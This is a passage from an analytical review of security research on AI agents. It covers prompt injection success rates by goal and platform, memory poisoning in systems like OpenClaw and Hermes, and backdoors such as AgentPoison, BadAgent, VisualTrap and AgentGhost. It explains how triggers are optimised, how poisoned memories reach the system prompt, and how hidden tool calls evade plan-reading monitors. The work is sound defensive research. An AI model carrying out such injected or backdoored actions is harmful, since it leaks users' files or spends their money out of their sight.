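|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a file | 62% | 26% | 77% | 72% |
| Download a package | 58% | 36% | 81% | 62% |

Specific instructions cut the success rate for sending files by more than half on the forum but barely changed it on RocketChat. With specific instructions, downloading succeeded more often than sending on the forum, while sending succeeded more often on RocketChat. This resembles the reversal in the RedTeamCUA results, though the models here are newer and the set of goals is different. RocketChat also differs from the forum here in that a model posing as an expert talks to the agent over several turns instead of leaving a single message.

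Across all platforms and both kinds of instruction, agents pursued 63.2% of the Download goals, 61.2% of the Send goals and 31.2% of the Post goals. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang give two reasons for the low Post rate. The first is that starring a repository has nothing to do with installing software, so it stands out. The second is that the Post goals appear only in plain language, which they found less effective on average (54.5%) than code (64.9%).

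The second reason explains very little, because the choice of goals also skews the comparison between language and code. The published percentages imply that 246 examples were in plain language and 198 in code. All 48 Post examples are in the plain-language set and pull its average down. Without them, plain language reaches about 60% and the advantage of code shrinks from roughly 10 points to 5, so about half of the apparent effect of the method came from the choice of goals. The Post goals, at 31%, are still far below the other plain-language goals.

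The poor fit with the user's task is therefore the more plausible explanation. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang also suggest that weaker models fail at Post goals because they can't manage the interaction, but that is less convincing since the score counts intention instead of completion.

### When the user has to judge

Zhang, Zhang and Zhang also built HITLCUA, a testing framework in which the agent can ask a simulated user, played by a language model acting as a novice, whether to continue. They tested four agents on the forum and OwnCloud, and the agents asked for advice in 36% to 76% of cases. The simulated user approved 55% to 83% of the requests. Three people without expertise who answered the same questions approved 69% to 77%.

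Attacks succeeded more often in all eight comparisons when the user was asked for approval, by 7.8 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.1 on the forum, the success rate doubled from 21.2% to 42.4%. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang conclude that the user's approval reassures the agent and amplifies the attack. The results are better evidence that asking the user failed to protect anyone. The evidence for amplification is weak because three of the eight increases are about 3 points, which looks like one extra success among 33 examples.

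RedTeamCUA's figure of 7.6% for Operator assumes that the user refuses whenever Operator asks about a harmful step. A user might well refuse to delete a directory of security settings but might approve installing one more package, because it looks like what they asked for. So the goal can change how well a defence works even when the agent responds to both attacks in the same way.

### Three explanations for the differences

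A method may work better for some goals than for others because the model recognises some harms more readily, because some goals need more steps, or because some fit the user's task better, so that the agent mistakes the attacker's request for part of the job. These explanations call for different remedies. If theft fails because it takes many steps, it will succeed as agents become more capable, though their recognition of harm might improve too.

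RedTeamCUA records both attempts and completions, so it can roughly separate the effect of the number of steps from the effects of the other two factors. For the 2025 agents, the number of steps accounts for most of the difference between kinds of goal. Averaged over platforms, the attempt rates show little sign that agents recognised one kind of harm more readily than another. The agents that Liao and colleagues tested attempted availability attacks about as often as other attacks, although Zhang, Zhang and Zhang had left availability attacks out of II-Bench, reasoning that models typically refuse anything so openly destructive.

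Recognition of harm and fit with the task are harder to separate. An agent that ignores a request to publish a password file on a forum may have noticed the harm, or it may have noticed that publishing files has nothing to do with installing software. The Post goals in II-Bench are the best available clue because they are the least harmful in the set and also the least successful. If recognition of harm were the main influence, we would expect them to succeed most often. But this is a single group of 48 examples, and it doesn't rule out a large effect of harm among goals that fit the task equally well.

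Newer models may also behave differently. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised some injections but followed others built from much the same template, so the template alone can't have decided the outcome. The goal, the platform, the user's task or chance must also have affected it, but the totals don't show which.

Comparing the two benchmarks does not settle whether attacks fail more often when the model recognises the goal as harmful. Attacks on Qwen3.7 succeeded 36.6% of the time in RedTeamCUA, while the related Qwen3.7-Plus scored 82.0% on II-Bench with loose instructions and 57.2% with specific ones. This gap would fit that explanation if the goals in II-Bench are less conspicuous, but it could also arise without the model recognising any harm. The RedTeamCUA figure counts completed attacks while the II-Bench figures count intentions, and the goals also differ in length and in how well they fit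 the task.

### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would vary the three properties separately. In the spreadsheet user's case, testers could vary the harm by having the injected text ask for either the private accounts file or a public price list, with both stored in the same folder so that the steps are the same. They could vary the number of steps by having the text ask the agent either to attach the file to a form that is already open or to compress it and upload it to another site. They could vary how well the attack fits the user's task by keeping the injected text the same and changing the user's request, so that it either includes uploading a file or involves only reading.

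The testers deliver each version both as a forum reply and as a chat message, which makes 16 combinations. They keep the construction the same throughout and always start the agent where it can see the injected text. For every run, they record whether the agent identified the text as an attack, whether it attempted the request and whether it completed it.

The explanations predict different results. If recognition matters, agents will attempt to send the accounts file less often than the price list, even when both requests fit the task. If the number of steps matters, a smaller share of attempts will succeed on the longer route. If fit with the task matters, changing only the user's task will change how often agents attempt the same request.

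The comparison between forum and chat tests whether goal and method are independent. Write r for the attempt rate. For the two files, the quantity of interest is

(r for accounts by chat − r for prices by chat) − (r for accounts by forum − r for prices by forum).

If the private file lowers the attempt rate by the same amount on both routes, the result is zero. With 100 runs for each combination, each of the four rates is based on 400 runs, and the margin of error for the whole expression is about ±10 percentage points. This takes 1,600 runs per agent, compared with 2,592 in RedTeamCUA. The runs would need to use many different files, threads and phrasings, because repeating one text 100 times mostly measures the effect of that particular text.

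The team would also have to decide beforehand what it means by independence. Suppose that replacing the accounts file with the price list raises the attempt rate from 10% to 20% on the forum and from 40% to 80% in chat. The rate doubles on both routes, so the goal has the same effect on each if the team compares ratios. But the increase in percentage points is four times as large in chat, and someone estimating how many more attacks will get through needs that comparison.

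## Whether memory poisoning is a method of its own

The memory note that makes the spreadsheet user's agent send off the accounts file can be worded the same as the forum reply. Two recent reviews disagree about whether using memory this way is a different method. Damianakis and Psounis regard attacks through memory, like those through tool descriptions or messages from other agents, as "new channels carrying familiar constructions". Truong-Le and colleagues treat memory poisoning as a separate class if the attack cannot work without the poisoned memory, but not if the memory merely delivers instructions.

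Part of this disagreement is about what to classify. Damianakis and Psounis classify texts, and their definition excludes how a text is delivered, so no experiment could make memory a seventh class of PIAtlas. Truong-Le and colleagues classify the process by which an attack works, and they accept that memory is sometimes only a channel. There is also the practical question of whether a red team that has tested a text on a web page can predict what the agent will do when it reads the same text from memory. If so, the team needs only a few extra tests to check that memory can carry the text. Otherwise it has to test memory separately, with attacks and defences specific to memory.

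The word "indispensable" is also hard to apply. The memory seems indispensable to today's attack, because today's forum thread is harmless and there would be no attack without the note. But the attacker could have obtained the same file with a forum reply, so the memory wasn't indispensable to the goal. Truong-Le and colleagues' counting rule ignores differences in goal, which favours the first reading.

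### How an agent's memory works

*MemoryDojo* describes memory with two operations, and the formulas are simple enough to be useful. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), M_t is the state of the memory after session t, τ_t is the record of everything that happened in that session, and x_t is the user's request. Then

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t) and c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t).

U is whatever the system does to update its memory at the end of a session, which may include summarising or merging entries. ρ is whatever it does to choose the memories c_t that the model will see in the next session. The attacker changes one tool result but can't change the memory system, the user's request or the system prompt. The altered result becomes part of τ_t, U may write it into memory, and ρ may retrieve it weeks later.

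Real systems differ a good deal in both operations. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that MITRE investigated, keeps its memory in text files that it edits itself. It searches them by meaning and by keyword and gets back at most six passages. Hermes, another agent, has two stores of 2,200 and 1,375 characters and copies both into the system prompt at the start of every session, without searching them. Mem0 is a separate memory service that by default returns the five entries closest to a query. A-MEM also has a model write keywords, tags and links for each new entry.

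An attack can fail at each step. The agent may save nothing, or the memory system may rewrite the text and lose the part the attacker needed. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports tests of an attack called GhostWriter on several memory systems. The agents saved the malicious content in 98% of tests on average, and only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform content before saving it, ever lost it. That protection depends on the settings. For example, Chen, Xie and colleagues ran Mem0 in a mode that stores the submitted text directly.

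Rewriting can also create the danger. In an example from Chen, Xie and colleagues, a PDF for a new supplier contains a payment procedure valid only until June 30. The agent saves the payment details but leaves out the date. In July it treats the procedure as a standing rule and pays an invoice into an obsolete account. An evaluator who labelled only the text of the PDF would miss the omission that caused the mistaken payment.

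If the entry survives, the agent still has to load it during a later task. OpenClaw's search might never return a note about price updates while the user is planning a holiday, whereas Hermes would load the note regardless. The model then has to act on the entry, which happened 60% of the time on average in the GhostWriter tests. ExpeL was less vulnerable here too, because it presents memories as examples of earlier tasks instead of as facts. The wording also mattered. When the attacker wanted the agent to exceed the user's limits, for instance by sending email without review, descriptive texts worked much less often because agents tended to treat them as optional guidelines.

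### AgentPoison and write access to the database

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) designed AgentPoison, the earliest well-known attack on agent memory, for an attacker who can add a few entries directly to the agent's database, without persuading the agent to save them. The attacker also knows the encoder that the agent uses for retrieval, although triggers tuned on one encoder often worked on others. Someone also has to get the trigger into the user's request.

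They defend the first assumption by pointing out that a third party may host the memory or the agent may rely on an unverified source such as Wikipedia. The Wikipedia case makes write access harder to distinguish from ordinary content, since anyone can edit a page. But the attacker still puts the text directly into the knowledge base, whereas the web page that planted the spreadsheet user's note had to get past an agent first.

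The attacker has two objectives. Let a_m be a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent or the deletion of a patient's data, and let a_b be the correct action. The attacker tries to maximise both

Pr[ the agent takes a_m, given a request with the trigger ] and

Pr[ the agent takes a_b, given a request without it ].

The second objective matters because a user would soon notice an agent that had become worse at everything.

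The database holds past requests paired with solutions. The encoder converts each request into a list of numbers, and the agent retrieves the entries closest to the new request and uses them as worked examples. Each of the attacker's entries pairs an ordinary request containing the trigger with a harmful solution. An optimisation procedure searches for a trigger that moves any request containing it into a remote region of the encoder's space, where the only neighbours are the attacker's entries. A request without the trigger stays among the legitimate entries and retrieves those. The procedure also keeps the trigger fairly readable, so a filter for gibberish will tend to miss it.

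Chen, Xiang and colleagues tested this on agents for driving, question answering and health records. They added 20 poisoned entries to the driving agent's database of roughly 23,000, 4 to the question-answering agent's roughly 10,000, and 2 to the health records agent's roughly 700. On average, the agents retrieved poisoned entries in 81.2% of tests, and chose the harmful action in 59.4% of the tests where retrieval succeeded. The harmful outcome rate was 62.6%, and accuracy without the trigger fell by only 0.74%. With a single poisoned entry, the retrieval rate was still 62%.

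The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate, not the outcome rate. It is also unclear what the outcome rate measures. In one version of the health records agent, retrieval succeeded 96.7% of the time and the harmful action followed in 7.7% of those cases, but the harmful outcome rate was 68.9%. If the outcome required the harmful action, it could have occurred in at most about 11% of the tests. The outcome rate must therefore either include harm that came about in another way or be a share of a smaller group of tests. One sentence in the paper suggests that 62.6% is the share of harmful actions that had their intended effect. In that case, only about 30% of the tests went from retrieval to the harmful action to its intended effect.

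AgentPoison is also hard to place between memory poisoning and backdoors. Its creators call it a backdoor, because a trigger switches it on and the agent otherwise behaves normally. A survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), lists it under a joint heading for backdoors and poisoning. Truong-Le and colleagues class it as memory poisoning because the attacker compromises the retrieval database, although it seems to fit their backdoor class as well. Someone who records insertion and activation separately doesn't have to choose between the two classes, because the attacker gets in through memory and a trigger activates the attack.

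### Attackers who cannot write to the database

More recent attackers have to get their text past the memory system. *MemPoison* (2026) targets memory systems that keep only what seems worth keeping, and reports that earlier attacks fail against them. Such a system may keep the harmful content but discard the trigger as noise, so the attack combines the two in one statement that makes sense only with both. This is another triggered attack through memory, but here the attacker never accesses the database directly.

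In *InjecMEM* (2026), the attacker has one interaction with the agent and can't read or edit its memory. On the MemoryOS memory system, the best retrieval rate was 35.4% and the best attack success rate was 76.6%. An agent can't follow a memory it hasn't retrieved, so the success rate presumably either covers only cases where retrieval succeeded or comes from a different setting. If it covers only those cases and both figures come from the same setting, the attack succeeded end to end about 27% of the time.

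An attacker who can talk to the agent still has more access than a stranger on a forum. The spreadsheet user's agent takes requests only from its user, so this attacker would need either the user's session or a memory that several people share. The attacker in *MemoryDojo* is in a more realistic position for a computer use agent, because the agent itself fetches the altered content.

Truong-Le and colleagues' class covers both kinds of access. Of the 31 attacks in it that take effect when the agent recalls stored content, at most 10 enter when the agent writes to memory. The remaining 21 or more must enter another way, such as through a document database. A filter on what the agent saves would probably do nothing to stop those.

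### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an agent stores the attacker's content in 40% of trials, retrieves it in 50% of those, and acts on it in 30% of the trials where it was retrieved. Out of 1,000 trials, the agent stores the content in 400, retrieves it in 200 and acts on it in 60. End-to-end success is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6%.

A team that tests only part of this chain will report something else.

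| What the team tests | Starting point | Result that counts as success | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Clean memory | A malicious entry in memory | 40% |
| Retrieval | An entry the team planted | The entry appears in the model's context | 50% |
| Action | Text the team put in the context | The harmful act | 30% |
| Retrieval and action | An entry the team planted | The harmful act | 15% |
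| One session only | Clean memory | The harmful act before the session ends | 0% |
| The whole chain | Clean memory | The harmful act in a later session | 6% |

A paper could call any of these its attack success rate. The 40%, 50% and 30% figures also have different denominators. The storage rate and the 6% end-to-end rate are shares of all 1,000 trials. The retrieval and action rates are conditional, so each is a share of only the trials that passed the previous step.

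Multiplying rates from separate tests is risky too. Suppose half of the attacker's texts are mild and half are blunt. The agent stores 70% of the mild ones and 10% of the blunt ones, but it acts on only 10% of the mild ones it retrieves and 50% of the blunt ones. A team that tested storage on all the texts would find 40%, and a team that tested action on all of them would find 30%, just as before. With retrieval still at 50%, the product is again 6%. But the blunt texts that work best hardly ever reach memory, and the true end-to-end rate is

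½ (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1) + ½ (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3%.

To get the right answer, a team has to follow the same texts from one end to the other.

### Following one rule from storage to repair

Chen, Xie and colleagues built MemSecBench to do this. They reviewed twelve earlier evaluations and found that only two put malicious content into memory through the agent's normal interface and also fully verified a consequence outside the agent. AgentPoison does not meet the first requirement because it inserts the malicious entries into memory directly.

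MemSecBench labels each of its 310 cases on four axes. The carrier is the route by which the content arrives, which can be the user's messages, a file in the workspace, a reusable tool or skill, or outside content such as a web page. The memory type is the kind of information involved, which can be a user's profile, a record of past events, an organisation's rules or material from an outside source. The risk is the harm, such as leaked data or an unauthorised action. The failure mode is how memory goes wrong. For example, an agent might apply a rule outside its proper scope, trust a source it shouldn't, use expired information, or merge separate fragments into something unsafe. It might also recall a memory in the wrong context or act on one without checking it.

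In one case, a handover document for a community event allows organisers to give a partner the names and roles of adult volunteers without asking each volunteer again. The agent saves this as a rule. It later prepares another announcement, and this time the current instructions require fresh confirmation. The attack succeeds if a server record shows that the agent disclosed the names without it. Chen, Xie and colleagues give the case four labels: workspace file, organisational memory, data leakage and failure of scope.

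They tested 24 configurations, each combining OpenClaw or Hermes with one of four memory systems and one of three models: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. A judging model assessed every checkpoint except the first, and agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of a sample of 500 records. The table gives averages over the configurations, and its last column is calculated from the one before it.

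| Checkpoint | Share of all cases | Share of cases that passed the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes to memory | 91.1% | 91% |
| The memory contains the malicious rule | 84.2% | 92% |
| The agent recalls the rule in a later task | 76.1% | 90% |
| The agent adopts it | 53.7% | 71% |
| The consequence occurs | 50.3% | 94% |

The storage figures are probably higher than a stranger's attack would achieve. In the volunteers case, the user's own request tells the agent to save the exception to long-term memory, whereas the spreadsheet user never asked the agent to remember anything from the planted page. The malicious content arrives in the user's messages in 135 of the 310 cases, and comes from outside content that the agent fetches in only 54.

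The adoption figure gives Damianakis and Psounis some support. Attacks failed most often when the model read the text and decided whether to follow it, and a model reading a forum reply makes the same decision. Comparatively few attacks failed at storage or recall.

But changing the memory system also changed the results, even with the same cases and model. With MiniMax-M3 on Hermes, end-to-end success was 34.8% with the built-in memory and 48.7% with Mem0. Nearly all of the difference came from storage. The malicious rule persisted in 59.4% of cases with the built-in memory and 87.1% with Mem0, while the share of stored rules that led to harm fell slightly, from 58.7% to 55.9%. On OpenClaw, Mem0 lowered end-to-end success with all three models. Chen, Xie and colleagues ran each case only once per configuration, but the 14-point gap on Hermes, over 310 cases, is unlikely to be chance. A red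 team that tested only the model's response to web pages couldn't have predicted that gap.

The two kinds of attack also differ in the repair they require. After the task ends, a forum reply leaves nothing to remove from the agent unless the agent saved it. For the poisoned cases, Chen, Xie and colleagues ran a separate test in which they asked the agent to check its memory and correct anything unsafe. The agents removed or neutralised the malicious rule 86.3% of the time, but they did so while keeping all the legitimate memories in only 56.1% of cases. The second figure matters because an agent could score well on removal alone by deleting everything. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, the rate of successful repair was 93.3% on OpenClaw but 24.0% on Hermes, which suggests that the surrounding software greatly affects whether an agent can repair its memory.

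### Planting and triggering as separate tests

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits the attack in two. The system uses a model to generate attacks on OpenClaw and similar agents, along with the files and web pages needed to run them. An "inject" case starts with clean memory and succeeds if it ends with malicious text from the environment in one of the agent's permanent files, or with a malicious skill installed. A "trigger" case starts with the text or skill already planted and succeeds if the agent then does something harmful. Li, Hu and colleagues don't let the attacker send messages as the user because they consider that unrealistic, and they argue that an agent has little reason to refuse when its own user asks it to edit a file.

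The permanent files include one each for long-term memory, the agent's standing instructions, the user's profile and the agent's persona. Li, Hu and colleagues selected 30 cases for each file and each phase, did the same for skills, and added 30 ordinary injections that act within one session.

A model's results can differ greatly between the two phases. For OpenClaw's memory file, the inject rate was 70.0% with GPT-5.4 and 73.3% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a team that tested only storage would have found them about equally vulnerable. But the trigger rates were 43.3% and 93.3%. Multiplying each model's two rates, which gives 30% and 68%, does not measure end-to-end success, because the trigger cases start from text that the generator wrote, not from what the agents saved in the inject cases. The mild and blunt texts above show how far off such a product can be.

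The rates also come from a selected set, because Li, Hu and colleagues kept only cases in which a trial agent, OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro, had already fallen for the attack. After 1,500 generated cases, the attack had worked in 20.1% of inject cases, which plant a text, and 46.1% of trigger cases, which exploit one. On the finished benchmark, the average success rates against OpenClaw over four models were 65.7% for inject and 69.2% for trigger. Selection therefore hid most of the difference in difficulty between the two.

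Li, Hu and colleagues classify attacks by risk and strategy as well as by phase and file. Memory is one of the places an attacker can poison, "poisoned memory propagation" is one of the twelve strategies, and "poison propagation", which includes carrying false information into memory, is one of the nine risks. An attack that plants a note in memory could therefore have memory as its location, method and goal. Persistence caused the same difficulty in the schemes based on stages, and splitting the attack into phases doesn't remove it.

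The most interesting figures for the dispute are the success rates by strategy. On OpenClaw, poisoned memory propagation succeeded in 19.0% of inject runs and 66.7% of trigger runs, while misleading interfaces worked well in the inject phase and much less well in the trigger phase. If memory were only a channel, one might expect the same strategies to do best in both phases. But the cases in the two phases also differ in other ways, and the percentages could come from as few as seven inject cases run on three models. The results justify a proper comparison, but they are too weak to rely on.

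### Where the remembered text ends up

Vendors' documents give automatically saved memory no authority, but some agents, such as Hermes, copy their memory into the system prompt. Li, Hu and colleagues note that in the agents they study, poisoned files can enter the system prompt as authoritative guidance, and they think this makes a model more likely to obey them.

The attacker's text then begins as material the model should only work on and ends up among the developer's instructions. An attacker on a forum who wants that authority has to imitate the format of a higher channel, which is structural spoofing, but one whose text gets into such a memory can write a plain sentence, because the agent itself moves it in with the instructions. Damianakis and Psounis could consistently count this as delivery, but it changes which of the model's decisions the attacker has to influence, so a defender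 couldn't safely ignore it.

Li, Hu and colleagues' benchmark allows a rough check, because it includes both ordinary injections and malicious texts already planted in an agent's file of standing instructions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, followed 23.3% of the ordinary injections and 63.3% of the planted texts. Claude Code followed 16.7% and 13.3%. Planting the text in the file may therefore have helped the attacker a great deal against Codex but not at all against Claude Code. The comparison is only suggestive, because the attacks in the two groups were different, each group had only 30 cases, and the file held standing instructions rather than memories.

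### What evidence would settle it

The most direct evidence would come from testing defences. If memory is just another channel, a defence that makes a model ignore an instruction on a page should also make it ignore the same instruction when it comes back from memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of four routes by which content enters memory, concludes that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. This suggests treating memory poisoning as a separate method, but those defences are incomplete against immediate injection too. A proper comparison needs to measure the defences against both attacks, using the same texts and the same agent.

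The ratings by Truong-Le and colleagues leave the same gap. They give limited protection as the rating for two defences against AgentPoison, filtering out unnatural text and rephrasing the query. Both defences target the wording of the request, and AgentPoison optimises its trigger to read naturally. The weak results could therefore be due to how well the trigger was optimised as much as to the use of memory.

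A better test could use the spreadsheet user's agent. The testers write several instructions to upload the accounts file and deliver each one in three ways. In the first, the agent reads the instruction in today's thread. In the second, the testers copy it word for word into the agent's memory and make sure the agent retrieves it. In the third, the agent reads it on a page, saves whatever it chooses, and starts a new session a week later. The testers run each version with and without each defence, and record whether the instruction was stored and retrieved, and whether the agent attempted and completed the upload.

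Comparing the first two conditions would show whether the model treats remembered text differently from text on a page. If attempts are equally common and each defence reduces them by the same proportion, Damianakis and Psounis's view would be enough to predict what the model does once it sees the text. Comparing the second condition with the third would show what storage and retrieval contribute. If the entries the agent writes itself are much more or less effective than the original wording, a team can't judge the attack from the text on the page.

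Some defences seem likely to work better in some conditions than in others. A monitor that checks for drift from the user's task has a good chance of detecting an upload in the middle of a price update. But when the agent reads the planted page, it only saves a note, which may look routine. Marking outside text as untrusted could protect the agent when it first reads the text but fail a week later if the mark is lost when the agent saves it. The testers could check this by running the third condition again with the source stored beside each note. If attempts then fell to the level for the forum reply, the lost mark would explain the difference, and a developer could fix the problem in the memory system without retraining the model.

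## Whether backdoors belong in the same framework

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model or another component of the agent, and it appears only when a trigger is present. In the backdoor attack on the spreadsheet user, the attacker changed the model before the user ran it, and an ordinary phrase in the thread triggers the upload. The trigger can be text, an image or a structural feature, according to *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025). One structural example is a harmless-looking page element with a particular identifier.

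An injected instruction has to get a model to obey the wrong person. A backdoor trigger doesn't have to mean anything, because the attacker has already trained the model to respond to it. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions in the thread will therefore find none.

### Two requirements

Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRAE*, describe an agent as a policy π that takes the task T, the current screen o and the history h, and returns an action. Let o ⊕ δ be the same screen with the trigger on it, a* the attacker's chosen action, and π′ the policy after tampering. The attacker wants

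Pr[ π′(T, o ⊕ δ, h) = a* ] to be close to 1, and

Pr[ π′(T, o, h) = the correct action ] to be close to what it was for π.

To achieve both objectives, the attacker trains the model on a mix of clean examples with correct answers and poisoned examples with a* as the answer, minimising the sum of the average errors on the two groups. AgentPoison pursues the same two objectives, but through a database.

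Reporting only the attack's success rate or only the agent's ordinary performance could make a failed backdoor look perfect. *Hidden Ghost Hand* (Cheng, Hu et al., 2025) tested older backdoor methods on OS-Atlas, a model for operating phones. One method, which uses a fixed sentence as its trigger, produced the attacker's type of action in 100% of triggered tests. But on ordinary steps, the agent chose the right type of action only 74.6% of the time, down from 97.0%, and a user would soon stop using such an agent. Another method, which put examples in the prompt instead of training the model, left ordinary performance at 97.0% but never produced the attacker's action.

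The paper's own attack, AgentGhost, scored 100% with the trigger and 96.1% without it. The paper reports that the attack lowers ordinary performance by about 1%, which is right for that test. On a version with higher-level instructions, though, performance fell from 86.0% to 82.9% overall and from 85.6% to 70.8% for scrolling. Someone who could compare the agent with the original model might notice that it had become worse at scrolling, even without knowing about the trigger.

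Another useful measure is how often the agent takes the attacker's action when the trigger is absent. Luo and colleagues use app icons in phone notifications as triggers, so they measure how often a harmless notification from another app sets off the backdoor. Ordinary test tasks might contain no notifications and so would miss these false activations.

### BadAgent

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first demonstrations of a backdoor attack on agents built from language models. The attacker has a model's weights, fine-tunes the model on poisoned examples and publishes the result. The victim either uses the published model as it is or first fine-tunes it on clean data. The attacker needs no access to the victim's machine, but needs people to choose this model over others.

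The tests covered three tasks. An agent that ran operating system commands downloaded and ran a malicious program when the user's request contained the trigger. A web navigation agent clicked an invisible button in a page's code, and a shopping agent bought a particular product whenever it came across one. The first attack requires someone to put the trigger into the agent's input. In the other two, the attacker leaves the trigger on a website and waits for an agent to encounter it.

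Across three models of up to 13 billion parameters and two fine-tuning methods, the agents performed the attacker's action in 85% to 100% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. The result without the trigger may rest on very few tests, because the scores for ordinary web navigation are all multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests only about 13 test items. With no false activations in 13 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

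It is also unclear how much poisoned data the attack needed. Wang and colleagues say they poisoned 50% of the fine-tuning data, but their main results for one model, ChatGLM3-6B, are identical to those they list elsewhere for 100%. With 20% poisoned data, the attack's success rate on the operating system task was 35% with one fine-tuning method and still 100% with the other. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the attack used at most 500 malicious examples, which take little effort to produce, but that these were a large share of the fine-tuning data. The results don't show that a few malicious examples in a very large training set would have the same effect.

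For the operating system and shopping tasks, Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning the models on clean data. The attacks still succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, even when the defender knew which layers the attacker had changed. This may be because clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to the trigger.

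### Where an attacker can put a backdoor

An attacker can also place a backdoor outside the model. Besides the skills, workflows and tools mentioned earlier, Truong-Le and colleagues list policies and chat templates as possible locations. A chat template is the file that arranges the system prompt and messages into the single text that a model reads. The backdoor in Agent Security Bench consists of planning demonstrations in the system prompt and involves no training. Zhang, Huang and colleagues imagine the attacker as a hired prompt writer.

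| Place of insertion | What the attacker needs | What a defender could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | A way to add examples to data that a developer will use | The examples, if the developer has kept them |
| Model weights or an adapter | The ability to train a model and get others to use it | The weights and the supplier's records |
| Chat template | Control of a file distributed with the model | The file |
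| Planning demonstrations | Control of part of the system prompt | The prompt |
| Skill or tool | Control of a package or service that the agent loads | The package's text and code, though a remote service can change after inspection |

Defenders can read a prompt, a template or a skill in a way that they can't read a model's weights, though the harmful part may still be hard to spot. The planning demonstrations are the closest of these to an ordinary injection, because they are text in the model's context. The main difference is that they were already in a trusted place before the user arrived.

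### Backdoors in agents that operate a screen

To click a button, an agent has to choose the button and then find its coordinates in the screenshot. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisualTrap*, attacked only the second step. They added a 20-by-20-pixel patch of noise to 10% of the screenshots used to train a model to locate things on a screen, and changed the answer for each of those screenshots to the position of the patch. The attacker contributes training data but never handles the model.

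The attack still worked after fine-tuning on clean examples of complete tasks, which is developers' usual next step. When Ye and colleagues had poisoned the whole model, it clicked the patch 73% to 91% of the time on phone tasks and 91% to 98% on web tasks. They also built an agent in which GPT-4o wrote the plans and the poisoned model only located the buttons. This agent clicked the patch 82% to 88% of the time on web pages but only 39% to 42% on desktop screens, perhaps because the desktop screenshots had a much higher resolution. Its written plan is correct and only the click is wrong, so a monitor that reads plans would not detect the attack.

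AgentGhost's backdoor activates only when the user's request contains a particular phrase and the session is in a particular state, such as following a certain earlier step or showing a certain screen. The agent then makes one hidden tool call and returns to the user's task. In AgentRAE, the attacker activates the backdoor remotely by sending the victim a message through an ordinary app, whose icon appears in the notification.

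In the table, the results from Ye and colleagues and from Cheng and colleagues are each for one model, and those from Luo and colleagues are ranges over four agents. Ordinary performance means finding the right element in the first paper, choosing the right type of action in the second, and taking the right action in the third.

| Study | Trigger | Attacker's action | Success with the trigger | Ordinary performance, clean model and backdoored model |
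|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Patch of noise | Click on the patch | 94.8% | 79.0% and 78.7% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Phrase plus session state | Make a hidden tool call | 100% | 97.0% and 96.1% |
| Luo and colleagues | App icon in a notification | End the task, go to the home screen or click | 90% to 96% | 56% to 75% and 56% to 71% |

Luo and colleagues also showed agents without a backdoor notifications that contained written instructions. These injections succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time. Attacker content in a notification can therefore be very effective as a backdoor trigger even where it almost never works as an instruction. The comparison may overstate the backdoor's advantage, because these small models might have ignored or misread instructions that a larger model would follow.

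The evidence that the backdoored agents behave normally is weaker than it looks. Luo and colleagues scored agents one step at a time on recorded screens, and even their clean agents got every step right in only 0% to 12% of tasks. With so few tasks completed, a user would hardly notice if a backdoor made an agent worse. All three studies backdoored open models, mostly with 7 billion parameters or fewer. They show what someone who controls the training can do to such models, not how likely a commercial agent is to contain a backdoor.

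### Triggers and goals vary separately

An attacker can use the patch in VisualTrap for different goals, because whoever places it decides what the agent will click. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the patch sits on a button that accepts all cookies, but it could sit on an advertisement or a payment button with no further training. The same patch can therefore be used to breach confidentiality or to steal money.

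AgentRAE trains a model to link each of ten icons to a different basic action, such as clicking, typing or going back. Luo and colleagues propose sending several notifications in a row to compose a longer attack, so ten triggers could serve many more than ten goals. An attacker could also give one goal many triggers, for example by training the spreadsheet user's model to upload the accounts file after any of five phrases. If a red team found one phrase and had the developer filter it out, the other four would still work.

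The triggers also differ in who controls them. The survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025) describes DarkMind, an attack that needs no trigger in the user's input because it activates within the model's reasoning. It also describes BadJudge, which backdoors an evaluator model so that it inflates the scores it gives other models. Red teams often use a model to judge whether an attack succeeded, so a backdoor like this could affect the test.

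Some goals are hard to see in the agent's actions. In *SlowBA*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce extremely long reasoning whenever a certain kind of pop-up appears, and then take the correct action. The attacker maximises the delay on screens with the pop-up while keeping accuracy there close to normal, and keeps both speed and accuracy normal on other screens. *SlowBA* reports large delays with accuracy largely intact. A red team that checked only for wrong clicks would record almost no successful attacks, although an agent that misses the deadline on a form has failed its user.

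### Same harm, different access

The case for one framework is that backdoors and injections share the same attacker goals and harmful actions, so blocking uploads protects the accounts file from both. A backdoor's trigger can even arrive in a forum post, as an injection can. A test for any of these attacks also has to reach the moment of activation. A team that left backdoors out of its records altogether might forget to ask where its model came from.

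One argument against including backdoors is that they involve different attackers and defenders from other attacks. Far fewer people can plant a backdoor than can post in a forum. The defence starts before the agent is running, with the people who choose suppliers and check what those suppliers deliver. The agent's developer may be able to add a filter or an approval step, but usually can't examine how another company trained the model.

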